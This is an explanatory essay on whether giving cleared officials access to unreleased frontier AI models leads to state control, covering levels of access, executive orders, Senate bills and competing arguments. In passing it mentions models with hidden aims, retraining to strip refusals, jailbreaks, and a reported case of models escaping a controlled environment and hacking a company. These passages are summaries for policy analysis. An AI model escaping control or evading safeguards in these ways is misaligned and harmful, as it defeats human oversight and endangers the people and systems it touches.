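# Does cleared government access to internal AI models lead to state control?

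## What cleared access is, and what counts as state control

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Each company uses its new models internally before it sells them, and sometimes instead of selling them. An internal model is one that its developer runs or uses but has not released to the public. Outsiders can't easily check internal models, and one proposed remedy is cleared access, which gives officials or experts with security clearances confidential access to a developer's models or records. A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, usually granted after a background check.

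The worry about cleared access is that a government that sees a powerful model may then delay it, use it or take it. State control means a government's power to decide how a company builds, uses or releases a model, or who owns it. It ranges from a veto over one release to full ownership. Whether access leads to control is a causal question, so the two need separate definitions.

### Why internal models are hard to see

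The case for government access to internal models starts with the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that the most advanced systems will first exist within the companies that develop them, and that some may never leave. The reasoning is mostly economic. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labor, so a company may earn more by using a model to do part of their work and speed up the next model than by selling it to customers. The next model can then do more of the researchers' work. Keeping a model internal also prevents competitors from using it.

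Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence that companies already behave this way was limited, because companies publish little about internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Companies are also under pressure to release products, since holding one back can lose them customers to a rival. The pattern in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, from public release for fear of misuse, but it later released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5.

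Even a short period of internal use matters if nobody outside the company can observe it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that after a release, users report problems, researchers run tests, journalists write about the system, and competitors look for weaknesses. The company doesn't control this information, and internal use produces none of it. The internal system may also differ from anything on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code.

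Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how American and European rules deal with internal AI systems. The rules are often unclear about whether internal use counts at all. They call for assessments at set moments, while an internal system may change every day. And regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist, yet they must know that a company has a covered model before they can demand information about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, even when they are willing.

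Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers that could arise before a model is released. A model with hidden aims of its own might help build its successors, or a few people inside a company might use a very capable model to gather power unnoticed. A check that begins at release would come too late for both. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share information on internal capabilities, tests and safety measures with relevant government agencies, and suggest that companies might get energy supplies and better security in return. The argument for visibility doesn't settle who should look or how deeply, so one can accept it and still reject that recommendation.

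### Levels of access

Officials use the word "access" loosely. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." As Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted, this could mean using a model through a company-run service, running a version on government machines, or using one to test the security of classified networks. These arrangements give the government very different things. Access can be divided into six levels, ordered roughly from the least an official could carry away to the most.

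The lowest level of access is a briefing. Company staff tell cleared officials that a model exists, roughly what it can do and when the company plans to release it. The officials leave with their notes and what they remember. A briefing provides little evidence about the model, but it fills the gap that Kwon and Casper describe. An agency that already has the legal power to demand documents can use that power once it knows which company to ask and what to ask about.

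Written records hold more detail than memories and are easier to share. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials learn what the company has concluded about its own models, but Kwon and Casper observe that neither law gives them a way to verify it. California officials may pass reports on to the federal government. Records can also include much more than summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, logs and internal documents, as distinct from access to the model itself. Someone who left with source code and training details would have much of what is needed to build a similar model. Records therefore belong near the bottom of the scale only if they are limited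 to summaries and test reports.

The next form of access is supervised queries, in which officials put questions to the model while the developer watches or keeps a log. This is a form of what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls black-box access, in which testers see the model's outputs, and sometimes its written reasoning, but none of its internal workings. The outputs may show much less than the model can do, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, results depend on their skill in drawing an ability out, and the safeguards on a public version can hide an ability altogether. Officials leave with transcripts, and if the model finds software flaws, a single transcript might contain a working attack.

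With unsupervised use, officials run the model on their own tasks and the developer doesn't see what they ask. They learn how much it helps with their work, and they keep what it produces, such as code, analysis or a list of vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, seems to have reached about this level in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the agency had held full access for about a week and that the White House had yet to set clear parameters for its use. The agency keeps the output but doesn't have the model itself, so the company can still end its access by closing the account.

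Inspecting a model's internals means examining more than its outputs. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies them can run it. As it runs, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can study for signs of what it is computing. Grey-box access gives testers some of this material, while white-box access gives them all of it, including the weights and the architecture. Testers can then use more powerful search methods and may retrain a model to remove its refusals, which helps them better estimate what a malicious user could do with it. They could take measurements and trade secrets about the design. Whether they could also take the weights depends on whose machines they use and on technical limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this kind of access as rare so far and dependent on the developer's discretion.

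The highest level of access is a copy of the weights. An agency with its own copy and enough computing power can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and retrain it without asking the developer. A bill before the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights from developers on request for evaluation. A developer can end a briefing or close an account, but it has no comparable way to recall a copy. Even this level of access falls short of possessing the developer, because the agency wouldn't get the company's staff or its next model.

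### CAISI and the NSA

The same level of access can mean different things depending on which agency has it. In the United States two bodies matter most.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. So a developer that gives CAISI access to its model may also be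 giving other agencies access.

CAISI is also small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses its new name, but the older abbreviation is still more familiar. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press account, citing two former officials, that an informal link with the White House was already in place. Critics quoted in that account feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought the move might bring it more prominence and money.

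The NSA, by contrast, gathers foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and protects government networks. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency as a combat support agency within the Department of War and lists computer network operations among its tasks. The agency also has a formal role in judging AI models. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold that the NSA's director sets. The NSA could therefore have a use for the same capabilities it assesses.

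A clearance determines who may see a secret but doesn't restrict what the agency may do with it. That restriction comes from a purpose limit, a rule that information obtained for one purpose, such as safety review, may not be used for another.

### Steps of state control

Control also comes in degrees. The steps below run from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Step | What the government can do |
|---|---|
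| Advance notice | Learn of a model before its release, with time to react |
| Influence over release | Delay or stop a release, or attach conditions to it |
| Choice of users | Decide who may use the model and who may not |
| Priority use | Put its own agencies ahead of other customers, or claim uses that the company would refuse |
| Conditions on development | Set rules for training, computing power, staff or security |
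| Shareholding | Hold part of the company, with whatever votes and board seats come with the shares |
| Ownership | Direct the company or its key assets as the state's own |

Advance notice does not give a government control by itself, but it is on the scale because it gives the government time to act. The US federal government has demanded it before, in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results. Actual control begins with influence over release. Officials can influence who uses a powerful model by helping to pick trusted partners, the organizations that may use it before or instead of general release. They can also exclude users. For instance, the US Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that named exports now need a licence.

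The order is rough towards the top, since a small shareholding may give a government less say over a model than a veto would. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out thirteen groups of policy levers. In the discussion beneath it, a co-author remarks that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. The US government could have a large say over cyber and weapons uses without owning any of it. Control can also come without a legal power, through leverage, which is the ability to make a developer comply by threatening something it values. For example, a large customer might hint that it will cancel its contracts.

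People in this debate often confuse appropriation, militarization and nationalization. Appropriation means that the state takes a model, its weights or its secrets, with or without payment. If an agency demanded weights for a safety test and then kept a copy for its own operations, it would have appropriated the model, even though the company stayed private. Militarization means turning a model or its developer's work toward military and intelligence purposes. The NSA's experimental use of Mythos is an example. According to Defense One, officials told the New York Times that the agency was testing the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA did this under an arrangement with Anthropic, so it had not appropriated the model. Nationalization means transferring a company or its key assets to state ownership, as would happen if Congress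 bought out a developer's shareholders and put its laboratories under a federal department.

"Soft nationalization" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government ownership in any form, applies it to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. *Soft Nationalization* extends it to almost any government lever, including closer oversight. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a staged path from visibility (reporting and model evaluations) through conditional permission to operational integration. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis comes, and the essay describes continued private ownership under a special regime of government oversight as more likely. That may be a good forecast, but a definition of soft nationalization that included the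 first stage would settle the argument in advance, because every test by CAISI would already qualify. The term is more useful if it means state control without full ownership, exercised through contracts, conditions, vetoes or minority shareholdings, and doesn't cover merely inspecting a model.

### The question and the three answers

The question is whether a step up the scale of access makes a step up the scale of control more likely.

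It is hard to know what the government would have done without access. Suppose a company builds a model that can break into well-defended networks. Officials ask to see it, and a few months later they restrict its release. Access came before control, but the model's abilities could have caused both, and the government might have acted just as fast based on the company's own announcement. Control can also lead to access, since a government that becomes a shareholder can use its position to ask for more information. A better test is to compare similar models, or similar industries, where officials had different degrees of access. Advance notice is weak evidence, because nobody can examine an unreleased model without learning that it exists. The answer may also depend on the level of access and the agency. Handing weights to the NSA could raise the odds of control even if briefing a civilian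 tester does not.

People hold three main views on whether cleared access leads to state control. Some think it does, because officials who see what a model can do will want it and will have learned how to get it. Others think access makes a takeover less likely, because an informed government has less reason to panic and seize what it doesn't understand. A third group thinks access makes little difference, because state control of such a powerful technology is coming anyway or is desirable in itself.

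## The view that access leads to control

Most people who hold this view expect access to lead to control gradually rather than through a sudden seizure, and they think this can happen even if nobody in government wants control at the start. In their account, officials learn what a powerful model can do and come to treat it as a national security matter. Once they have reviewed it, they share the blame for any harm that follows, so they ask the company for changes, such as a delay or a shorter list of customers. The company may refuse, but refusing is worse for it than agreeing. After a few rounds, the requests effectively become rules.

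### How a request could become a rule

Executive Order 14409 made the argument more concrete in June 2026. Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. They can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

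Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, is most concerned that the NSA's threshold is secret. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she describes the order as part of the "securitization" of AI, a term from security studies for recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, which a small circle of people decide on outside ordinary politics. Hurel doesn't object to government access as such. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers. Because the American criteria are secret, nobody outside the US government can argue that a model falls below the threshold.

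There is less direct evidence that reviewing a model makes officials feel responsible for it, though the incentive is easy to see. Suppose an agency examines a model for 30 days and raises no objection, and criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital network. Congress will ask why the agency let it through. If the release goes well, the agency gets little credit, so caution is safer for its officials. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who helped dismantle US airline regulation in the 1970s. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under "never completely escapable pressure" to protect the companies it regulates. That supports the idea that responsibility changes how officials behave, but Kahn's regulators protected established companies rather than taking them over.

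Officials do seem to ask for conditions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited its release of the GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. It also describes a June 5 national security directive that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive does not cover inspection, but it gives companies a reason to hesitate before refusing any government request.

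The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary review to become effectively mandatory even without government threats. It told clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to turn into "de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company, so a developer that skipped the review might be in a weaker position if sued over a later accident. It might also face informal pressure once its competitors had signed up. The firm compares this to a California certification scheme that covers only companies selling to the state but could shape what other customers expect. This is a prediction by lawyers whose job is to warn clients early. It describes compliance by habit, which can be burdensome without giving the government a veto.

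Hurel adds that each company negotiates alone. Trusted-partner status may be worth money, and a company that the Pentagon has just labeled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, is in a weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request. Hurel thinks a shared standard wouldn't remove the pressure but would let companies resist it together.

### What its holders are afraid of

People who accept much of this argument disagree about what would be lost. Thierer is mainly concerned about competition and free expression. He argues that if officials help decide which models go ahead, companies will spend their effort on pleasing officials, and newcomers will struggle. AI models also produce speech, so power over a model can become power over that speech. As an example, he says the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has used vague powers over broadcast licenses to threaten stations for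 their news coverage. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Thierer raising the same concern about the June order, which he called a win for the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and a possible route to control over content.

Most of Thierer's evidence, though, concerns governments that already owned something or could revoke a license. Access to a model for 30 days gives officials neither ownership nor the power to revoke a license. His case is stronger on why control would be harmful than on whether access leads to it.

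Other free-market groups are closer to the middle. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the order's rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system and give future administrations too much leverage. The point about future administrations is a good one, because a company that trusts today's officials can't choose their successors.

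Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes how access could lead to control shared by the state and the largest companies. The order doesn't say how long the trusted partners' "early" access lasts, or when anyone else gets the model. If a developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. The developer would gain protection from competitors, and the White House would gain a say over who uses the technology. Companies may therefore not want to refuse, even if refusing carried no penalty.

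David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also blames the companies, but because their chief executives frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses. Ma (2026) reported his reaction to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for 50% public ownership of AI companies in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Sacks opposed the bill but said he could "almost support" it as a "stupidity tax" because of those predictions. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could end in a government AI with great power over information and behavior.

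Sacks's explanation involves public warnings and a public reaction to them, not cleared access. Thierer likewise traces the latest talk of nationalization partly to Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too powerful for immediate release. If they are right about the cause, a developer that kept officials out but continued its public warnings would still invite state ownership.

### A bill that joins access to nationalization

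The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy demand developers' code, data and weights, and would also have the department study nationalization. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies to developers as soon as they take steps to start a training run, so they would have to hand over these materials even for unreleased models. A company might argue that a purely internal model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition requires. A developer that refused to comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and a ban on releasing the system.

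The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program, with classified tests for dangers such as loss of human control. The program would also have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence, roughly, as AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, work alone for long periods and change itself in ways that might escape human control. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan covering licensing and the continuous monitoring of AI hardware, followed by yearly updates. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

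The bill itself wouldn't nationalize anything, and it gives the department no express power to block a model that tests badly. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring "testing and approval". The text sets a lower bar than approval, since release depends only on taking part and supplying what the department asks for, although the department could cause long delays by repeatedly asking for more. The blog Chemical Facility Security News was more careful in its *Review* (2025). It acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but argued that a duty to provide information, backed by heavy fines, already amounts to regulation and "would be certain to morph" into an active form of it. That prediction is too strong for a program with no new funding. But the bill doesn't specify what the department may do with the weights after testing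 them, or require it to delete its copy, and this would worry any developer.

Blumenthal, a sponsor of the bill, instead presents the program as a way for the federal government to watch for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to his statement in Capitol Releases. Hawley, another sponsor, called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

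The bill is weaker evidence that access leads to control than it first appears. The senators wrote nationalization into the text before the program had tested any models, so the program's findings could not have given them the idea. If the bill became law, however, it would link access to control by requiring the office that tests models to also draft options for controlling them and to report every year.

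The 2025 bill hasn't come close to becoming law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Almost a year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election, and Trump had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Wider Senate talks on AI safety then stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). By the end of September, Hawley was promoting another bill, which would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents,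 and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described him as at odds with much of his party. The 2025 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Which steps need access

Much of the path from knowledge to control is open to a government that has never seen an internal model.

| Step | What can happen without access | What access adds |
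|---|---|---|
| Officials learn what a model can do | They read company announcements and tests of released models | Detail and earlier warning |
| They treat it as a security matter | A public incident or a company's own warning persuades them | A secret assessment that outsiders can't dispute |
| They become responsible | Critics blame them for doing nothing | Critics can blame them for reviewing the model and letting it pass |
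| They ask for conditions | They make broad demands, such as a ban on some users | Demands about particular abilities, before release |
| Refusal becomes costly | They can threaten contracts or exports | Companies can also lose trusted-partner status |

Several recent moves toward control fit the middle column. In July 2026, two members of the House introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Hawley and Blumenthal also cited public hacking incidents when they pressed for a vote. Even the export order that restricted two Anthropic models in June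 2026 reportedly began with a flaw that Amazon's researchers found, according to War on the Rocks.

Access probably matters most for responsibility and timing. An official who has spent a month with a model can no longer plead ignorance. One who sees it before release can also ask for a delay while no customer depends on the product and few people know it exists. This part of the argument is hard to check because a company might agree privately, leaving as little public evidence as if there had been no agreement.

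The evidence is mixed on whether refusing the government hurts companies. Companies and their allies have beaten the White House at least once. In May, a few last-minute calls sank an earlier draft of the order about three hours before the signing ceremony, although the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026). Lennett names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks among those who applied the pressure. The draft allowed for 90 days of government access before release to other partners, and the version Trump signed in June allowed for 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little appetite to regulate the industry. The export order came days later, and the Center for American Progress now argues that the government's separate steps add up to a licensing system. Resistance evidently works better at some times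 than at others, and perhaps better for companies with friends in the White House.

Voluntary access can also become compulsory because people think voluntary review is too weak. Another essay in Just Security calls the lack of a mandatory review the order's main flaw. If Congress agreed and passed a law after open debate, access would become compulsory by public choice rather than by the gradual slide that Thierer and Hurel describe.

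### How likely the whole sequence is

Much of the argument's appeal is that each of its five steps sounds plausible, but a sequence of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 70% each, it falls to 17%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. The sequence also ends with conditions on a model's release or development. State ownership, which Thierer and Sacks fear most, would take further steps, probably including an act of Congress and a great deal of money.

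Supporters of the argument have two good replies. The first is that a single shock could cause several steps at once. If attackers used a reviewed model to black out a city, officials would treat it as a security matter, take the blame and demand conditions within days, so 80% would be too low an estimate for each step. The second is that every review is another chance for the sequence to happen. If each review had a 5% chance of leading to lasting controls, and the reviews were independent, 20 reviews would produce them with a probability of about 64%. The reviews wouldn't be fully independent, because an agency that had passed ten models without trouble might relax, and companies would learn how to bargain.

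Even a reliable estimate for the whole sequence wouldn't measure the effect of access, because in some cases the state would have taken control anyway. If the chance of state control were 33% with cleared access and 25% without it, access would add eight percentage points. The chance without access is unlikely to be small, because public incidents and company warnings can already bring a government most of the way to taking control. Access could even lower the chance of state control if officials who can see a model are less likely to panic about it.

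## The view that access makes a takeover less likely

Some people who worry about a government takeover think secrecy makes one more likely. Here a takeover means the heaviest kinds of state control, where the government takes a model or directs the company that built it. If officials first hear of a dangerous model through a leak or an accident, they may have only days to respond, and the powers they can use that quickly tend to be blunt, such as an export ban or an emergency seizure. Officials who have followed the model for months can instead ask for a better safeguard or a short delay.

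### The argument from surprise

Bailey (2026) gives the clearest version of this view in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In early May 2026, the president's chief economic adviser said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, as drugs are. By that evening, the White House chief of staff had backed away from the idea. Bailey blamed the confusion on an administration "caught flat-footed" by Mythos. He argued that a government with no reliable way to anticipate new abilities can only react to them, so officials need early and sometimes classified information about what companies find in their own tests.

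Bailey's example shows haste, but the idea lasted about a day and led to no takeover. It is also unclear how surprised officials were. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial from two weeks earlier, noted that Anthropic had briefed the government. Bailey's partial answer is that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and a company can't easily keep officials informed while they treat it like a foreign adversary. A briefing may also be too little access to prevent surprise, since officials who can't test a model may not know how seriously to take the company's description.

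In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Delaney and Acharya wrote that policymakers were "flying blind" about internal models and needed rules in place "before a crisis forces reactive overregulation". They proposed requiring companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and their security plans, and having CAISI test models earlier in development. They based their warning on nuclear power, arguing that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, a public backlash led to rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013.

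The nuclear comparison supports only part of the argument. Federal regulators had licensed Three Mile Island and could inspect it, so a lack of access can't explain the backlash. An AI accident could frighten the public just as much if officials had been watching the model. The government responded to Three Mile Island by regulating the industry more heavily, but did not nationalize it.

The Cairo Review more directly links a loss of visibility to a takeover, listing it as one of four triggers that could push Washington toward harder forms of control. An example is a jump in ability that regulators learn about too late or can't evaluate for themselves. It argues that the main danger in the United States is leaving companies alone until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention.

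The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models partly fits that description. Officials acted three days after release, on an outside report of a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models could find the same software flaws. Officials who already knew that might have asked for a fix and left the models available. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks said the government had warned Anthropic first and the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If Sacks is right, the two sides disagreed about how serious a known problem was, and earlier access might not have settled the disagreement.

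### Secrecy as a reason to seize

Secrecy could also provoke a takeover without any leak or accident. Officials who can't see inside a company have to guess what it has, and security agencies tend to plan for bad cases. One bad case is the unnoticed power grab that Stix and colleagues describe. A government that can't rule out such a power grab has a reason to step in even if it has no use for the model. Access would give an innocent company a way to reassure officials.

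Theft raises a similar problem. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies need help to protect their internal models from foreign governments, and that a stolen model could strengthen the Chinese military. If officials can't check a company's security, they may decide that only a government facility is safe enough. But each official a company lets in is also another possible source of leaks. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

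Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, has made a cruder version of the argument. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that Silicon Valley would bring on nationalization if it took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Karp isn't a neutral forecaster, because Palantir benefits when technology companies cooperate with the Pentagon. His warning also concerns military work rather than access for inspectors. A company that let safety inspectors see everything but refused military work would satisfy Stix and colleagues and still risk the nationalization Karp warns of.

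### Access for safety and access for advantage

People who want officials to see internal models have different reasons, and the reason affects what officials would do afterwards. A safety tester can give a model back when the tests are finished, but an agency that defends or attacks computer networks needs to keep using it.

Stix and colleagues are mainly interested in safety. They want agencies to get their information before a company starts using a system internally. They also want companies and governments to agree on emergency procedures in advance, which could leave officials with less to improvise in a crisis. They don't claim any of this would prevent nationalization. In a footnote, they set that possibility aside and say that many of the dangers of internal use would remain if the government took over.

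Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also say that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, for now, is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. They would regulate large developers as companies, because a rule based on the computing power used in training can miss a small but capable model. Under such a law, officials could ask about a developer's internal work without first knowing that a particular model existed.

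Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants access largely for national advantage. In May 2026 he said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefense, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the NSA, for example, to have "the most capable hacking tools". The administration was reportedly split over whether spy agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate models first. Himes wanted Commerce involved too, and he urged the government to cultivate its relationship with Anthropic instead of damaging it. So he opposed coercing the company, but his case for access depends on the NSA using the models it sees.

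In June, after Anthropic had shown the House Homeland Security Committee what Mythos could do, its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, gave a defensive reason for access: "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed*, 2026). This reason is closer to a safety motive, but it still requires the government to keep using the models. Delaney and Acharya combine the two motives, calling internal models both a serious vulnerability and America's greatest technological advantage. A law based on their argument would need a purpose limit to keep the two motives separate.

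### OpenAI's plan and its critics

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes giving the government information without giving it a veto. It says that policymakers know too little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and secure computers. The most capable models would then have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

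OpenAI also proposes that private, CAISI-certified organizations regularly assess the largest developers, to cover models that a company keeps for itself. The assessors would examine highly capable internal models, security and progress toward self-improvement, and would report to CAISI. OpenAI has an interest in an evaluator that can't stop its products, but it says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. It also wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later, so the ban on blocking releases might not last.

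Khan (2026) goes through the plan provision by provision in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it measures, so those companies would help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan also questions the need for private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

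Khan also complains that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. The deadline makes this worse, since the rule would have the least force when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes. OpenAI wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress canceled those laws before CAISI was ready, officials could know less about internal models than they do now.

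The lack of a veto is also a problem for the argument from surprise. An informed government can choose a narrow measure only if the law provides one. Suppose CAISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company released it anyway. Officials would know about the danger, but OpenAI's plan would give them no way to block that release alone, so they might still turn to emergency powers.

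In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a power of that kind. He wants the government to be able to block a model after independent testing, but only for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three, and with protection against political favoritism. He writes that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best if they don't use them too hastily. He says Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 partly so that later laws could target risks that had become clear. People who expect access to lead to control could fairly point out that Anthropic went from supporting disclosure to supporting a veto in about a year. But Congress would have to pass this veto openly and could write its limits into the law.

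### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company has an internal model with a dangerous ability. Without access, officials discover the ability 60% of the time and take over in half of those cases, so the risk of a takeover is 30%. With access, officials always know about the ability, so access lowers the risk only if they take over in fewer than 30% of cases.

Calmer officials would not be enough to make a takeover less likely. If early notice reduced the takeover rate among informed officials from 50% to 40%, they would be less likely to overreact to any given discovery, but takeovers would still become more common because officials would know about the ability every time rather than only sometimes.

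In general, let *d* be the chance that officials discover the ability without access, *L* the chance that they take over after learning late, and *E* the chance that they take over after learning early through access. Access lowers the risk when

*E* < *d* × *L*

Supporters of access think *L* is high, because officials who learn late will panic, and *E* is low, because officials who learn early have better options. Opponents mostly dispute that *E* is low. They think officials who have examined a model will be more motivated to take it and will know better how to do so. People who think state control is coming anyway expect *E* and *L* to be similar and *d* to be close to 100%, so that access changes little.

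The value of *d* deserves more attention. The case for access is stronger when officials would probably have found out anyway. If secrets usually come out and *d* is 90%, access helps as long as *E* is below 45%. If companies keep secrets well and *d* is 20%, *E* has to be below 10%.

The argument about secrecy adds the risk that officials who have discovered nothing might still take over on suspicion. If they did so in 10% of the cases where the ability stayed hidden, the risk without access would rise by 0.4 × 0.1, or four percentage points, to 34%. Access would then make a takeover less likely whenever *E* was below 34%. Testers might also miss the ability. If those cases turned out as they would have without access, the break-even point would stay the same, but access would change the risk less in either direction.

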